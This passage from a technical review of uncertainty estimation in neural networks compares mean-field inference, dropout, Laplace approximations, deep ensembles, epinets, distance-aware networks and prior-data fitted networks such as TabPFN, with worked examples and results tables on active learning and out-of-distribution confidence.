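Two hidden layers remove the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, with either approximation, a wide enough network of this depth can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

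For independent Gaussians, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. The weights leading to them are almost fixed, so their outputs are almost deterministic functions of x. One output supplies the mean. The other equals the square root of the desired variance, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the product of that output and weight has the desired variance. Dropout needs a more complicated construction because it cannot make individual weights almost fixed.

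The theorem also requires that dropout is not applied to the inputs. Suppose a network has a single input, which dropout removes with probability p. Whenever it does, the output is the same at every x. If p = 0.05 and the output's standard deviation is below 0.01 at two points, the mean outputs at those points can differ by at most about 0.13, however deep the network is.

To test whether training reaches the right variance, Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with the infinite-width GP at 300 points on the line through the two clusters, using networks with one to ten hidden layers. The approximations' standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. A prior with less variance made the approximations less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them.

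They then initialised two-layer networks with weight distributions that already had nearly the right mean and variance. After they gradually switched to the usual training objective, the extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared. The loss of uncertainty is therefore at least partly due to the objective, not only to the search for its maximum.

The KL penalty may help explain this. The construction with two units makes nearly all the weights almost certain, so their distribution is far from the prior. A weight whose standard deviation is a thousandth of its prior value adds at least 6.4 to the penalty. In a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, 2,500 such weights would add about 16,000. The first term of the objective depends only on the fit at the data, so extra variance in the gap does not improve it and cannot offset this penalty.

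Some researchers view mean-field inference more favourably. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that for networks with one hidden layer, HMC did better only in accuracy, and that combinations of several variational approximations competed with HMC while using much less computation. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the approximation becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper, but they tested it partly on classifying ImageNet photographs. Foong and colleagues compared variances directly on small regression problems, where an exact reference is available, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

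The choice of held-out data also affects the results. In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues sorted several standard regression data sets by one input variable at a time and held out the middle third. Mean-field inference had been among the best methods on random splits of these data sets, but on the new splits it failed on two of them, energy and naval, about as badly as an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty.

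### A case study in active learning

Foong and colleagues used the naval data set again to see how these errors affect queries. It has 11,934 data points about ship propulsion, each with 14 input variables. Most of the variation in the inputs is along a single direction, so many inputs lie roughly between others. They chose this data set because they had already seen active learning with approximate Bayesian networks fail on it.

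Each run began with five random labelled points. The algorithm then added the point with the highest predictive variance from the remaining pool, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated this 50 times. The experiment compared mean-field inference, Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.05, and the infinite-width GP, for one to four hidden layers. It left out HMC, which would have taken too long. The finite networks had 50 units per layer, and all the models used the same fixed noise level.

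The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts zero would score about 1.

| Model and choice of labels | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Infinite-width GP, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
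| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Querying by variance cut the GP's error to about a third of what random querying achieved. For a network with one hidden layer and mean-field inference, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, hardly better than predicting zero. When the points were chosen at random, the network was almost as accurate as the GP, so it could learn the function well enough from a reasonable set of points, and the higher error came from its choice of queries.

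The naval inputs form clusters, and the GP selected points from the corners of every one. The one-layer mean-field network selected too many points from clusters far from the origin and none from many others, including all those closest to the origin. At the end, its uncertainty was lowest in clusters near the origin where it had no labels, and highest in distant clusters that it had already sampled heavily. Dropout also missed many clusters, mainly because its variance stayed high where it already had labels, so it kept selecting points from the same places.

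Deeper networks had the same problem in milder form. The only clear gain over random choice was about 10%, for dropout with three hidden layers. The researchers selected a data set on which they expected failure, so the study doesn't show how often such failures occur. However, the infinite-width version of the same model succeeded with exact inference, which supports their explanation of this failure.

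### Where mean-field inference overstates the variance

The mean-field network's high variance at clusters it had already sampled seems to contradict the method's usual description as overconfident. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains how overestimated and underestimated variance occur together in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact answer is available.

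Suppose a linear model has two weights with prior variance 1. All the training inputs lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and their squared lengths add up to 99 times the noise variance. For a new input of length 1 on the diagonal, the exact variance is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. For an input of length 1 at right angles to the diagonal, the training data give no information, so the variance is still 1.

Mean-field inference gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known, which here is 1/(1 + 99/2) = 0.0198 for both weights. The approximate variance is therefore 0.0198 for every input of length 1, whatever its direction. This is about twice the correct value for inputs on the diagonal, and about a fiftieth of the correct value for inputs at right angles to it.

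Adding weights reduces the error in directions without data but increases it along the direction with data. With 1,000 weights and the same amount of data along one diagonal, each weight's approximate variance is 1/(1 + 99/1,000) = 0.91. This is nearly right in the 999 directions without data, where the exact value is 1, but 91 times too large along the diagonal. In a similar test with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field prediction at inputs like the training data was almost the same as the prior's.

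They prove a general version for models whose weights all have the same prior variance. The mean-field variance is never below the exact variance when both are averaged over the training inputs, and never above it when both are averaged equally over all directions. The ratio of the approximate variance to the exact one also averages exactly 1 over the perpendicular directions that diagonalise the exact posterior. In the example with two weights, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02.

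These results fit those of Foong and colleagues, whose approximations were underconfident at the clusters and overconfident between them. In both linear examples, the mean-field variance depends only on the length of the input. A maximum-variance rule would therefore pick the input farthest from the origin, even if it were already labelled. This resembles the behaviour on the naval data. The ranking of candidates is wrong whether the variance is mostly too small or mostly too large.

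Multiplying the approximate variance by a positive constant cannot correct how it ranks points, so active learning that queries the point with the highest variance would still make the same queries. Odgers and colleagues looked for the constant that best matched the exact predictions. In their regression tests, it was below 1 for data like the training set and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar data, so no single constant is right for both.

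The theorems cover only linear models. For neural networks, Odgers and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from one small example, in which the error bars at the data were much wider with 512 units per layer than with 16.

Both errors come from leaving out correlations, so one remedy is to keep some of them while limiting the computation required. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts the distribution on those, so weights that share a factor vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two thin matrices with ten columns each contain 20,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in the full weight matrix. This factorisation allows correlations but does not by itself guarantee the ones needed to raise the variance in a gap.

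### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the weights of a trained network, centred on their learned values, and takes its covariance matrix C from the curvature of the loss. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises sharply, because the data and prior determine the weights well there, and large in directions where the loss is flat. The full matrix includes the correlations between weights that mean-field inference leaves out.

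There are two ways to make predictions. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with each draw often gives very poor fits, because the loss stops following the assumed curvature a short distance from the centre. The linearised version instead treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. With g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the variance is

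v(x) = g(x)ᵀ C g(x)

This is Bayesian linear regression with the gradients as features, so there are as many features as weights. Variance starvation is therefore possible in principle, but networks often have more weights than observations, so the data leave some directions in weight space undetermined.

In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues found that the linearised version gave higher uncertainty between two clusters of data, as HMC did. It was also the only method they tested that did well on ordinary splits and avoided severe failures when they held out the middle of the data. They used small networks, with hyperbolic tangent units because ReLUs caused problems for the linearisation. Larger networks are difficult mainly because the time to compute the full covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Keeping only the matrix's diagonal takes little computation,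 but makes the weights independent again.

Applying the approximation to only the last layer, and keeping that layer's full covariance, takes less computation. For regression, this is the Bayesian last layer of Snoek and colleagues, and it has the same limits.

### Classification far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier usually becomes certain of one class as an input moves away from the origin. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a Gaussian over the weights can keep the confidence below 1. For two classes, with m(x) for the mean score difference and v(x) for its variance, a standard approximation to the average confidence is

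1/(1 + exp(−|z(x)|)), with z(x) = m(x)/√(1 + πv(x)/8)

Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant.

The earlier classifier with score difference d(x) = x had a confidence of 99.995% at x = 10. If its slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the confidence there is about 83% and stays near that value however large x becomes. If the slope's standard deviation is only 0.1, the confidence approaches a limit about one part in ten million below 1. A guarantee that confidence stays below 1 is therefore weak unless the weights are uncertain enough.

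For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that far from the data

|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights and λ is the smallest variance of those weights in any direction. As more data determine every direction, λ shrinks and the bound allows confidence to approach 1, much as variance starvation occurs in regression.

The theorem covers networks with two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with ten or more. They multiplied images of random noise by 2,000 and measured the average confidence. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer approximation lowered it from 98.7% to 17.4%, close to the 10% of a uniform guess. On MNIST, confidence stayed at 99.9% with the last-layer approximation, but fell to 55.6% with an approximation that covers all the layers and needs more computation.

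On more realistic unfamiliar images, the benefit was mainly lower confidence. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown photographs of house numbers, its average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%, so confidence was hardly better at ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones. These results also depend on the prior variance, which the researchers tuned using images of random noise as the unfamiliar data. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also near it.

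*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) presents a method that reduces confidence far from the training data to chance. The variance of a network with finitely many ReLU features grows only with the square of distance. The method adds a GP equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features placed at regular intervals along each input axis. An input activates more of these features as it moves outwards, so the variance grows with the cube of distance. The mean still grows only in proportion to distance, so z falls towards zero and every class ends up with the same probability.

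With one input, the added variance is s|x|³/3, where s sets its scale. For the classifier whose slope has a standard deviation of 0.1, with s = 0.01, confidence is still 88% at x = 2, the edge of the training data. It rises to 99.8% at x = 10, then falls to 94% at x = 100 and 57% at x = 10,000. A larger s would bring confidence down sooner but also lower it near the data.

Kristiadi and colleagues recognise that the basic version has little effect at moderate distances, so they also add the extra variance to the network's hidden features. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. When they tuned the method on ordinary validation data, the share fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Also tuning it on artificial noise images reduced the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2% but slightly worsened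 calibration on familiar images.

The method needs little computation because it adds the GP's prior variance without updating it on the data. This assumes that all the data lie near the origin, where that variance is negligible. An active learner that queries distant inputs would violate this assumption. The added variance would stay high at those inputs even after the learner received their labels, unless someone recentred the model or carried out the full GP update. In a gap in the data close to the origin, the version that uses only the inputs adds almost no variance, so the uncertainty there still has to come from the distribution over the weights.

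## Ensembles, distance-aware networks and pretrained predictors

Mean-field inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation all approximate the posterior distribution over a network's weights. Three other families of methods estimate uncertainty in other ways. Ensembles measure how much separately trained networks disagree. Distance-aware networks measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Pretrained predictors learn from many artificial data sets how uncertain a prediction should be, given the data at hand.

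### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. For M networks f₁, …, f_M, the prediction m(x) is the average output and the epistemic variance is the spread around it:

v(x) = Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − m(x))² / (M − 1)

For classifiers, the usual score is BALD's mutual information, with the members as the plausible models.

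Every ensemble member has to fit the same labels, so their predictions are similar near the data. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on their initial weights and can differ, including in gaps between data, where mean-field inference fails. Training adjusts all of a member's weights together, so the weights can offset one another at the data and still produce a different function for each member in between.

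The training loss doesn't make an ensemble's members disagree where data are missing. Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ = 0 at every training input. The loss doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at its starting value. The ensemble's variance at the input (0, 5) is then 0.25 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 25 if they have a standard deviation of 1. Engineers usually choose this scale to keep training stable, not to express a belief about the function. Many also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In this example it shrinks w₂ to zero in every member, so the variance at (0, 5) disappears even though the training data contain no information about w₂.

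Small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates. If the members' predictions at an input are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from M of them has a typical relative error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the highest estimated variance from thousands will therefore favour inputs where a small ensemble happens to overestimate the variance.

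### Randomised prior functions

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes how agreement between ensemble members can stop an agent from exploring. An agent that has never received a reward trains an ensemble to predict future rewards. All its training labels are zero, so every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the agent has never encountered. If they do, the agent has no reason to visit those situations.

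Their remedy is to add a different random network to each member and never train it. Member j predicts

fⱼ(x) + pⱼ(x)

where pⱼ is the fixed network, called a prior function, and training adjusts fⱼ until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, fⱼ has no reason to cancel pⱼ, so the differences between the prior functions tend to remain.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this gives exact samples from the posterior, provided each member also trains on labels with fresh noise added and with a suitable penalty on its weights. The smallest case has one weight w with prior variance 1 and one observation y at x = 1 with noise variance 1. A member draws a prior weight p and a noisy label y + e, then chooses its trained weight w′ to minimise

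(y + e − p − w′)² + w′²

The solution is w′ = (y + e − p)/2, so the member's total weight is (y + e + p)/2. Across members, this weight has mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which match the exact Bayesian posterior. Without the prior draw, the variance would be 1/4, and before any data arrive it would be 0 when it should be 1.

The procedure is closely related to Matheron's rule for Gaussian processes, which also draws a function from the prior and corrects it to fit the data. A GP's correction fades far from the data if its kernel decays with distance, whereas a network's correction there depends on its training and architecture. The proof doesn't extend to networks, and the variance far from the data depends on the scale of the prior functions, which the user must choose.

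Osband and colleagues tested the method on a grid with N rows, in which an agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences earns the reward, and each move to the right is slightly penalised, so an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. For ensembles of 20 networks with prior functions, learning time grew roughly as N³ on grids of up to 60 rows. Ensembles without prior functions could not solve the larger grids. Ensembles that penalised each network for moving away from its own starting weights also failed on them, even though this alternative, like prior functions, is exact for linear models. The researchers suspect that in a large network a penalty on the weights does too little to control the outputs.

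### What very wide ensembles compute

For networks of practical size, nobody can calculate an ensemble's variance in advance. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, do so in the limit of infinite width. Before training, such a network is a random function f₀, drawn from the infinite-width GP of the previous section. Training then changes it in a way that depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel t(x, x′), which is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. Under suitable scaling this kernel stays fixed during training. After training to zero squared error, the network computes

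f(x) = f₀(x) + t(x)ᵀT⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where T is the matrix of tangent-kernel values between the training inputs and t(x) is the vector of values between them and x.

This is Matheron's rule without noise, except that the starting function f₀ comes from a GP with the infinite-width kernel, while the correction uses the tangent kernel. The tangent kernel equals the infinite-width kernel plus a contribution from the weights before the last layer, and f₀ contains no randomness corresponding to that contribution. A standard ensemble is therefore not a sample from any Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width.

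The ensemble's variance still can't be lower than that of the infinite-width GP. With a = T⁻¹t(x), the random part of a member's prediction is f₀(x) − aᵀf₀(X), the error from predicting f₀(x) using the starting values at the training inputs. The GP uses the vector a that minimises the variance of this error. Compared with this GP, mean-field inference and dropout lost most of their uncertainty in gaps in the data, but a very wide ensemble with enough members would not.

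He and colleagues also add the missing randomness by giving each member an untrained random function whose covariance is the missing part of the kernel. The ensemble then samples the exact posterior of a GP with the tangent kernel. This ensemble's variance is never lower than the standard ensemble's, because the added function contributes independent variance.

With 20 training points in two clusters and networks of 512 units per layer, the modified ensemble closely matched the exact tangent-kernel GP, whereas the standard ensemble was overconfident outside the data. The researchers also trained ensembles to predict flight delays, using the first 700,000 flights of 2008 for training and later ones for testing. The modified ensemble did slightly worse than the standard one on flights soon after the training period and better as conditions changed. For networks trained on MNIST digits, the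 modification greatly reduced confident errors on images of letters, but it made no clear difference for CIFAR-10 networks shown house numbers. The theory also describes networks whose weights barely move from their starting values, so it leaves out feature learning, which most practical networks depend on.

### Disagreement that shrinks with size

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) reach a less favourable conclusion. They analyse models that have more features than observations, where the features are random and fixed and training adjusts only the final weights. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between one member and that infinitely wide model. It measures how much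 the prediction would change if the model were larger, which need not be related to how much it would change with more data.

If the features are Gaussian, the two quantities happen to agree up to a constant. The variance between members is

v(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − n − 1)

where v(x) is the variance of the corresponding GP for noiseless data, D is the number of features and n the number of observations. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as the GP does, but on a different scale. With 6 observations, going from 200 to 2,000 features cuts the variance to about a tenth. The formula also reproduces the example of the agent without rewards, because the variance is zero everywhere if all the labels are zero.

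With more realistic features, even the ranking can change. Dern and colleagues found that with 200 ReLU features and 6 observations, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the GP's across the input range. They cite experiments by Abe and colleagues on trained image networks, in which an ensemble's variance at an input correlated strongly with the improvement from using a single larger network.

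Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement between ensemble members also shrinks as networks trained in the ordinary way get wider. He widened small MNIST classifiers by factors of up to 64 and trained ensembles of ten. As width increased, accuracy hardly changed but the mutual information between label and member fell, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers. He suggests this happens because a wide network already averages over many smaller networks inside it. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, whose members disagree less because averages of many independent networks differ less than the networks themselves.

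As evidence of internal averaging, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten sub-networks that fitted the training data but differed as much as possible. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with internal averaging but doesn't prove it, because the search selected for differences and might find them even in a network that doesn't average internally.

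Kirsch also connects his result to tangent kernel theory, writing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, so their disagreement vanishes. This conflicts with the formula of He and colleagues, in which the random starting function f₀ remains part of the trained network. The disagreement vanishes only if every network starts from the zero function. The models of Dern and colleagues start from zero, which is why their variance disappears as the number of features grows. Whether a wide ensemble stays uncertain away from its data therefore depends on its starting functions, and randomised prior functions can control this directly.

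An ensemble whose members disagree less is not necessarily worse at finding unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's experiment, mutual information separated digits from clothing slightly better in the wider networks, although all its values were smaller. He notes that similar ensembles that Fellaji and Pennerath trained on CIFAR-10 got significantly worse at this. Shrinking all the uncertainties by the same factor doesn't change which inputs a maximum-variance rule selects, but it makes the upper confidence bound explore less.

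### Epinets

Training and running many large networks requires a lot of computation. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, proposed the epinet, a small network attached to a large one to imitate an ensemble. It receives the large network's features, often with the original input, and a random vector z called the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a different prediction function, as if it selected a different member. In a simplified form that is linear in z,

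f(x, z) = b(x) + zᵀ(l(x) + p(x))

Here b is the large network's output, l is a small trained network and p is a small random network that stays fixed, like a prior function. If z has independent standard normal entries, the epistemic variance is the squared length of l(x) + p(x). Training fits the network to the same labels for every z, which drives l towards −p at the training inputs, but l may not cancel p away from them.

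Osband, Wen and colleagues reported that epinets did better than ensembles of hundreds of networks while using far less computation. They judged the methods by their joint predictions of several labels, which depend on whether uncertainty is epistemic. For example, the probability of heads on a single toss is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair and for one whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/3 for the unknown coin, because a first head from the unknown coin makes a second more likely.

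The epinet has the same weakness as other ensembles, in that l could learn to cancel p where there are no data. If it receives only the large network's features, it also gives the same variance to any two inputs with the same features. Feature collapse can therefore give an unfamiliar input the same variance as a familiar one.

### Deep kernel learning

Distance-aware networks start from the Gaussian process. Deep kernel learning, the oldest of these methods, applies a GP kernel to a network's features φ(x) instead of to the raw inputs:

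k(φ(x), φ(x′))

With a suitable kernel, the variance still returns to its prior value far from the data, but distance is now measured between feature vectors. The network may map inputs that are far apart to the same feature vector, so the method does not guarantee that the variance returns to its prior value for inputs far from the training inputs.

Deep kernel learning usually trains the network and the kernel settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that this draws the features of the training inputs together. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows why it can also cause overfitting. Once the overall scale of the covariance matrix is optimised, the data-fit term is −n/2 for n training points, whatever the features are. Changing the features can then raise the likelihood only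 by making the training points more strongly correlated. This preference for simple explanations guards against overfitting in an ordinary GP with a few settings, but a network with thousands of weights can place inputs with similar labels close together, whether or not the inputs are related.

Ober and colleagues found that the resulting overfitting was sometimes worse than when the same network was trained without a GP. Averaging over the network's weights in a fully Bayesian way corrected the overfitting, but it requires the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

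### Networks that preserve distances

Another approach constrains the network so that different inputs keep different features. A common tool is spectral normalisation, which caps the factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. On its own the cap only stops distances from growing, and a layer that maps everything to zero would satisfy it. The guarantee against collapse comes from combining the cap with residual layers, which add their input to what they compute:

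h(x) = x + g(x)

If g can stretch distances by at most a factor α < 1, then

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

The lower limit holds because g can offset at most a share α of the difference between the two inputs.

The limits multiply from layer to layer. With α = 0.1, ten layers keep at least 35% of every distance, but with α = 0.5 the guaranteed minimum is only 0.1%. Suppose a GP with a Gaussian kernel of lengthscale 1 takes the network's output as its input, and its variance is close to the prior once that output is three lengthscales from the data. With α = 0.1, this is guaranteed for inputs at least 8.6 units from the data, and with α = 0.5, only for inputs more than 3,000 units away. Implementations often set the cap above 1, because a strict cap reduces accuracy, but this removes the lower limit. Layers with fewer outputs than inputs have no lower limit either, because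 they map some different inputs to the same output.

Even a strict guarantee applies to distances between raw inputs, which for photographs are differences between pixel values. Moving an image sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than replacing a small object in it, so two images can be far apart without differing in anything relevant to the label. The constraint is more meaningful for inputs such as temperatures and concentrations, if they are scaled sensibly.

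Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) combined spectral normalisation with a GP output layer in SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). They approximate the GP with random Fourier features, typically 1,024 of them, and use a Laplace approximation for the feature weights. SNGP's output layer is therefore linear in a finite number of features and can suffer from variance starvation. In regression with noise variance 0.01 and 50,000 observations spread evenly over the feature directions, the average variance would fall from 1 to about 0.0002. The variance shrinks less in classification. With two classes, an image that the network classifies with probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If p were 0.99 for all 50,000 images, the average variance would still be about 0.67. If p were 0.9, it would be 0.19.

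DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), the constrained deep kernel method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses inducing points instead, so the variance returns fully to the prior for features far from every inducing point, regardless of the size of the data set. As with any stochastic variational GP, the variance can still be too small near inducing points that have no data nearby.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), estimates uncertainty without a GP. It trains a network with residual layers and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training data. DDU treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under all of these Gaussians, and it uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The density falls towards zero with distance in feature space,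 so DDU treats a distant input as unfamiliar unless feature collapse has mapped it close to the training data.

Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound need a variance, however, so they can't use a density directly. A density also doesn't account for what can be inferred from the model. Suppose the function is known to have the form f(x) = θx, and there are many observations at −10 and 10. The density near 0 is very low because there are no data there, yet f(0) = 0 is certain. Osband and colleagues make the same objection to exploration bonuses based on how often an agent has visited similar situations.

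Variational Bayesian last layers, proposed by Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), give a proper variance with little extra computation. They train the features together with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For regression, this bound has a closed form and needs no sampling. With S for the covariance matrix of the last-layer weights, the variance is

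v(x) = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)

If the features are fixed and S is unrestricted, the best S is the exact posterior covariance. The variance is then that of ordinary Bayesian regression on the last layer and has the same limitation. Joint training regularises the features but doesn't require them to preserve distances. One can add spectral normalisation, which has the limits already described.

### Predictors trained on synthetic tasks

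A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a neural network, usually a transformer, that learns to make Bayesian predictions by training on many artificial data sets. *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes this training. For each data set, developers draw a random rule that relates inputs to labels, generate data from it and hide some of the labels. The network learns to predict the hidden labels from the remaining data. Given a real data set and new inputs, it then outputs a predictive distribution in a single pass, without further training.

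The coin from the start shows why this produces Bayesian answers. Suppose the developers generate each artificial task by drawing a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the fourth toss from the first three. When the first three tosses are heads, the fourth is also heads in 4/5 of tasks. To minimise its prediction loss, the network must therefore give heads a probability of 0.8 after three heads, which is the posterior prediction for a uniform prior. If the developers had generated only fair coins, the best prediction in training would have been 0.5, and the network would give 0.5 even after a hundred heads from a biased coin.

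The spread of a PFN's predictions away from the data therefore depends on how the artificial functions behave away from their own data. A perfectly trained PFN whose tasks came from a GP with a Gaussian kernel would reproduce that GP's variance. This variance returns to its prior value far from the data, but it can be much too small at moderate distances when there is little noise. If the artificial functions often changed abruptly outside the range of their data, the network would learn to give wide predictions there.

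Imperfect training is another source of error. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of a PFN's error. Context error comes from limited data and affects even exact Bayesian prediction. Prior error comes from real tasks that differ from the artificial ones. Amortisation error is the difference between the network's output and the exact posterior prediction under its own prior.

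To measure the amortisation error, Hülskamp and colleagues generated classification tasks from small Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, for which long sampling runs could approximate the exact answer. The PFN came very close to that answer. The remaining gap was largest for data sets whose sizes were rare in training. They also found that independently trained PFNs still disagreed somewhat after more training and with larger models, and that averaging several of them improved predictions. This disagreement reflects uncertainty left over from pretraining. It is separate from the uncertainty due to missing labels, which each PFN should already include in its prediction.

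These tests drew the new inputs from the same distribution as the data, so they don't directly measure accuracy far from the data, where training may be weakest. *TabCUQ* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers randomly divide each artificial data set into visible data and hidden labels. The network then seldom has to predict at an input far from the visible data, and small errors in these rare cases add little to the average loss. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that pretraining doesn't constrain the output at all for tasks that the prior can't generate. The architecture doesn't guarantee good behaviour there either, according to theoretical work by Nagler cited in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026).

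Comparisons with GPs show how much the match between prior and task matters. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5, a widely used PFN for tabular data, against GPs with default settings. They scored each 95% interval by its width, plus 40 times the distance from the interval to the true value if that value fell outside it. Lower scores are better. The table gives results at the lower of two noise levels, with errors and scores in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

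| Function | Inputs | Observations | GP error | TabPFN error | GP interval score | TabPFN interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.57 | 0.66 |

The GP's kernel suited the Griewank function extremely well and the Rosenbrock function badly. On the buckling problem the GP was more accurate than TabPFN but very overconfident: its intervals were only 0.04 wide on average, and nearly all of its score came from values that fell outside them. TabPFN's predictions were less accurate, but its intervals were wide enough to include almost every value.

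*TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) fitted TabPFN and GP regression to functions of one variable and tested them outside the training range of −1 to 1. TabPFN's prediction intervals were generally wider, and the share of values inside them was closer to the stated level, whereas the GP was often overconfident. This is encouraging evidence for pretraining on artificial tasks, as TabPFN does, at least for simple functions. The result may not hold in many dimensions or against a GP with a more cautious kernel.

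### Separating epistemic variance from noise

A standard PFN predicts noisy labels, so its variance combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, prove that even a perfect prediction of a single label doesn't determine how much there is of each. For example, if the prediction is Gaussian with variance 1, the function value could have variance 0.9 and the noise 0.1, or the reverse.

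Artificial data avoid this problem, because the program that generates them can record the noiseless function value and the noise variance at every input. Bergna and colleagues use both as extra training targets. Their network has one output for the distribution of the noiseless value and another for the noise variance, and it combines the two to predict the noisy label. At test time it receives only noisy data.

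They started from two pretrained models, TabPFN v2.5 and the similar TabICL, and retrained the last two layers on new artificial tasks. A fifth of the functions came from a GP with a Gaussian kernel, and the rest from random networks and decision trees arranged as causal models. In four fifths of the tasks, the noise varied with a single input variable. For comparison, they retrained the same models on the same tasks without the extra targets and chose queries by total variance.

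In a one-dimensional example, choosing queries by total variance placed them where the noise was high, while choosing by epistemic variance placed them in the region without data. The results on larger problems were less clear. One set of experiments tuned the settings of other machine-learning models, with deliberately noisy evaluations. After 100 queries chosen by the logarithm of expected improvement, the TabICL version with separate outputs came closer to the best settings than the unseparated version on five of eight tasks, and the TabPFN version did so on four of eight. Among 22 combinations of model and query rule, the separated TabICL model had the best average rank, 7.0, but the separated TabPFN model ranked 13.4, hardly better than random search at 13.6. On five standard test functions, separation improved the average rank among eight methods from 2.8 to 2.6 for TabPFN and from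 4.6 to 3.6 for TabICL. The smaller benefit for TabPFN is plausible because most of these functions had little or no noise to confuse with epistemic uncertainty.

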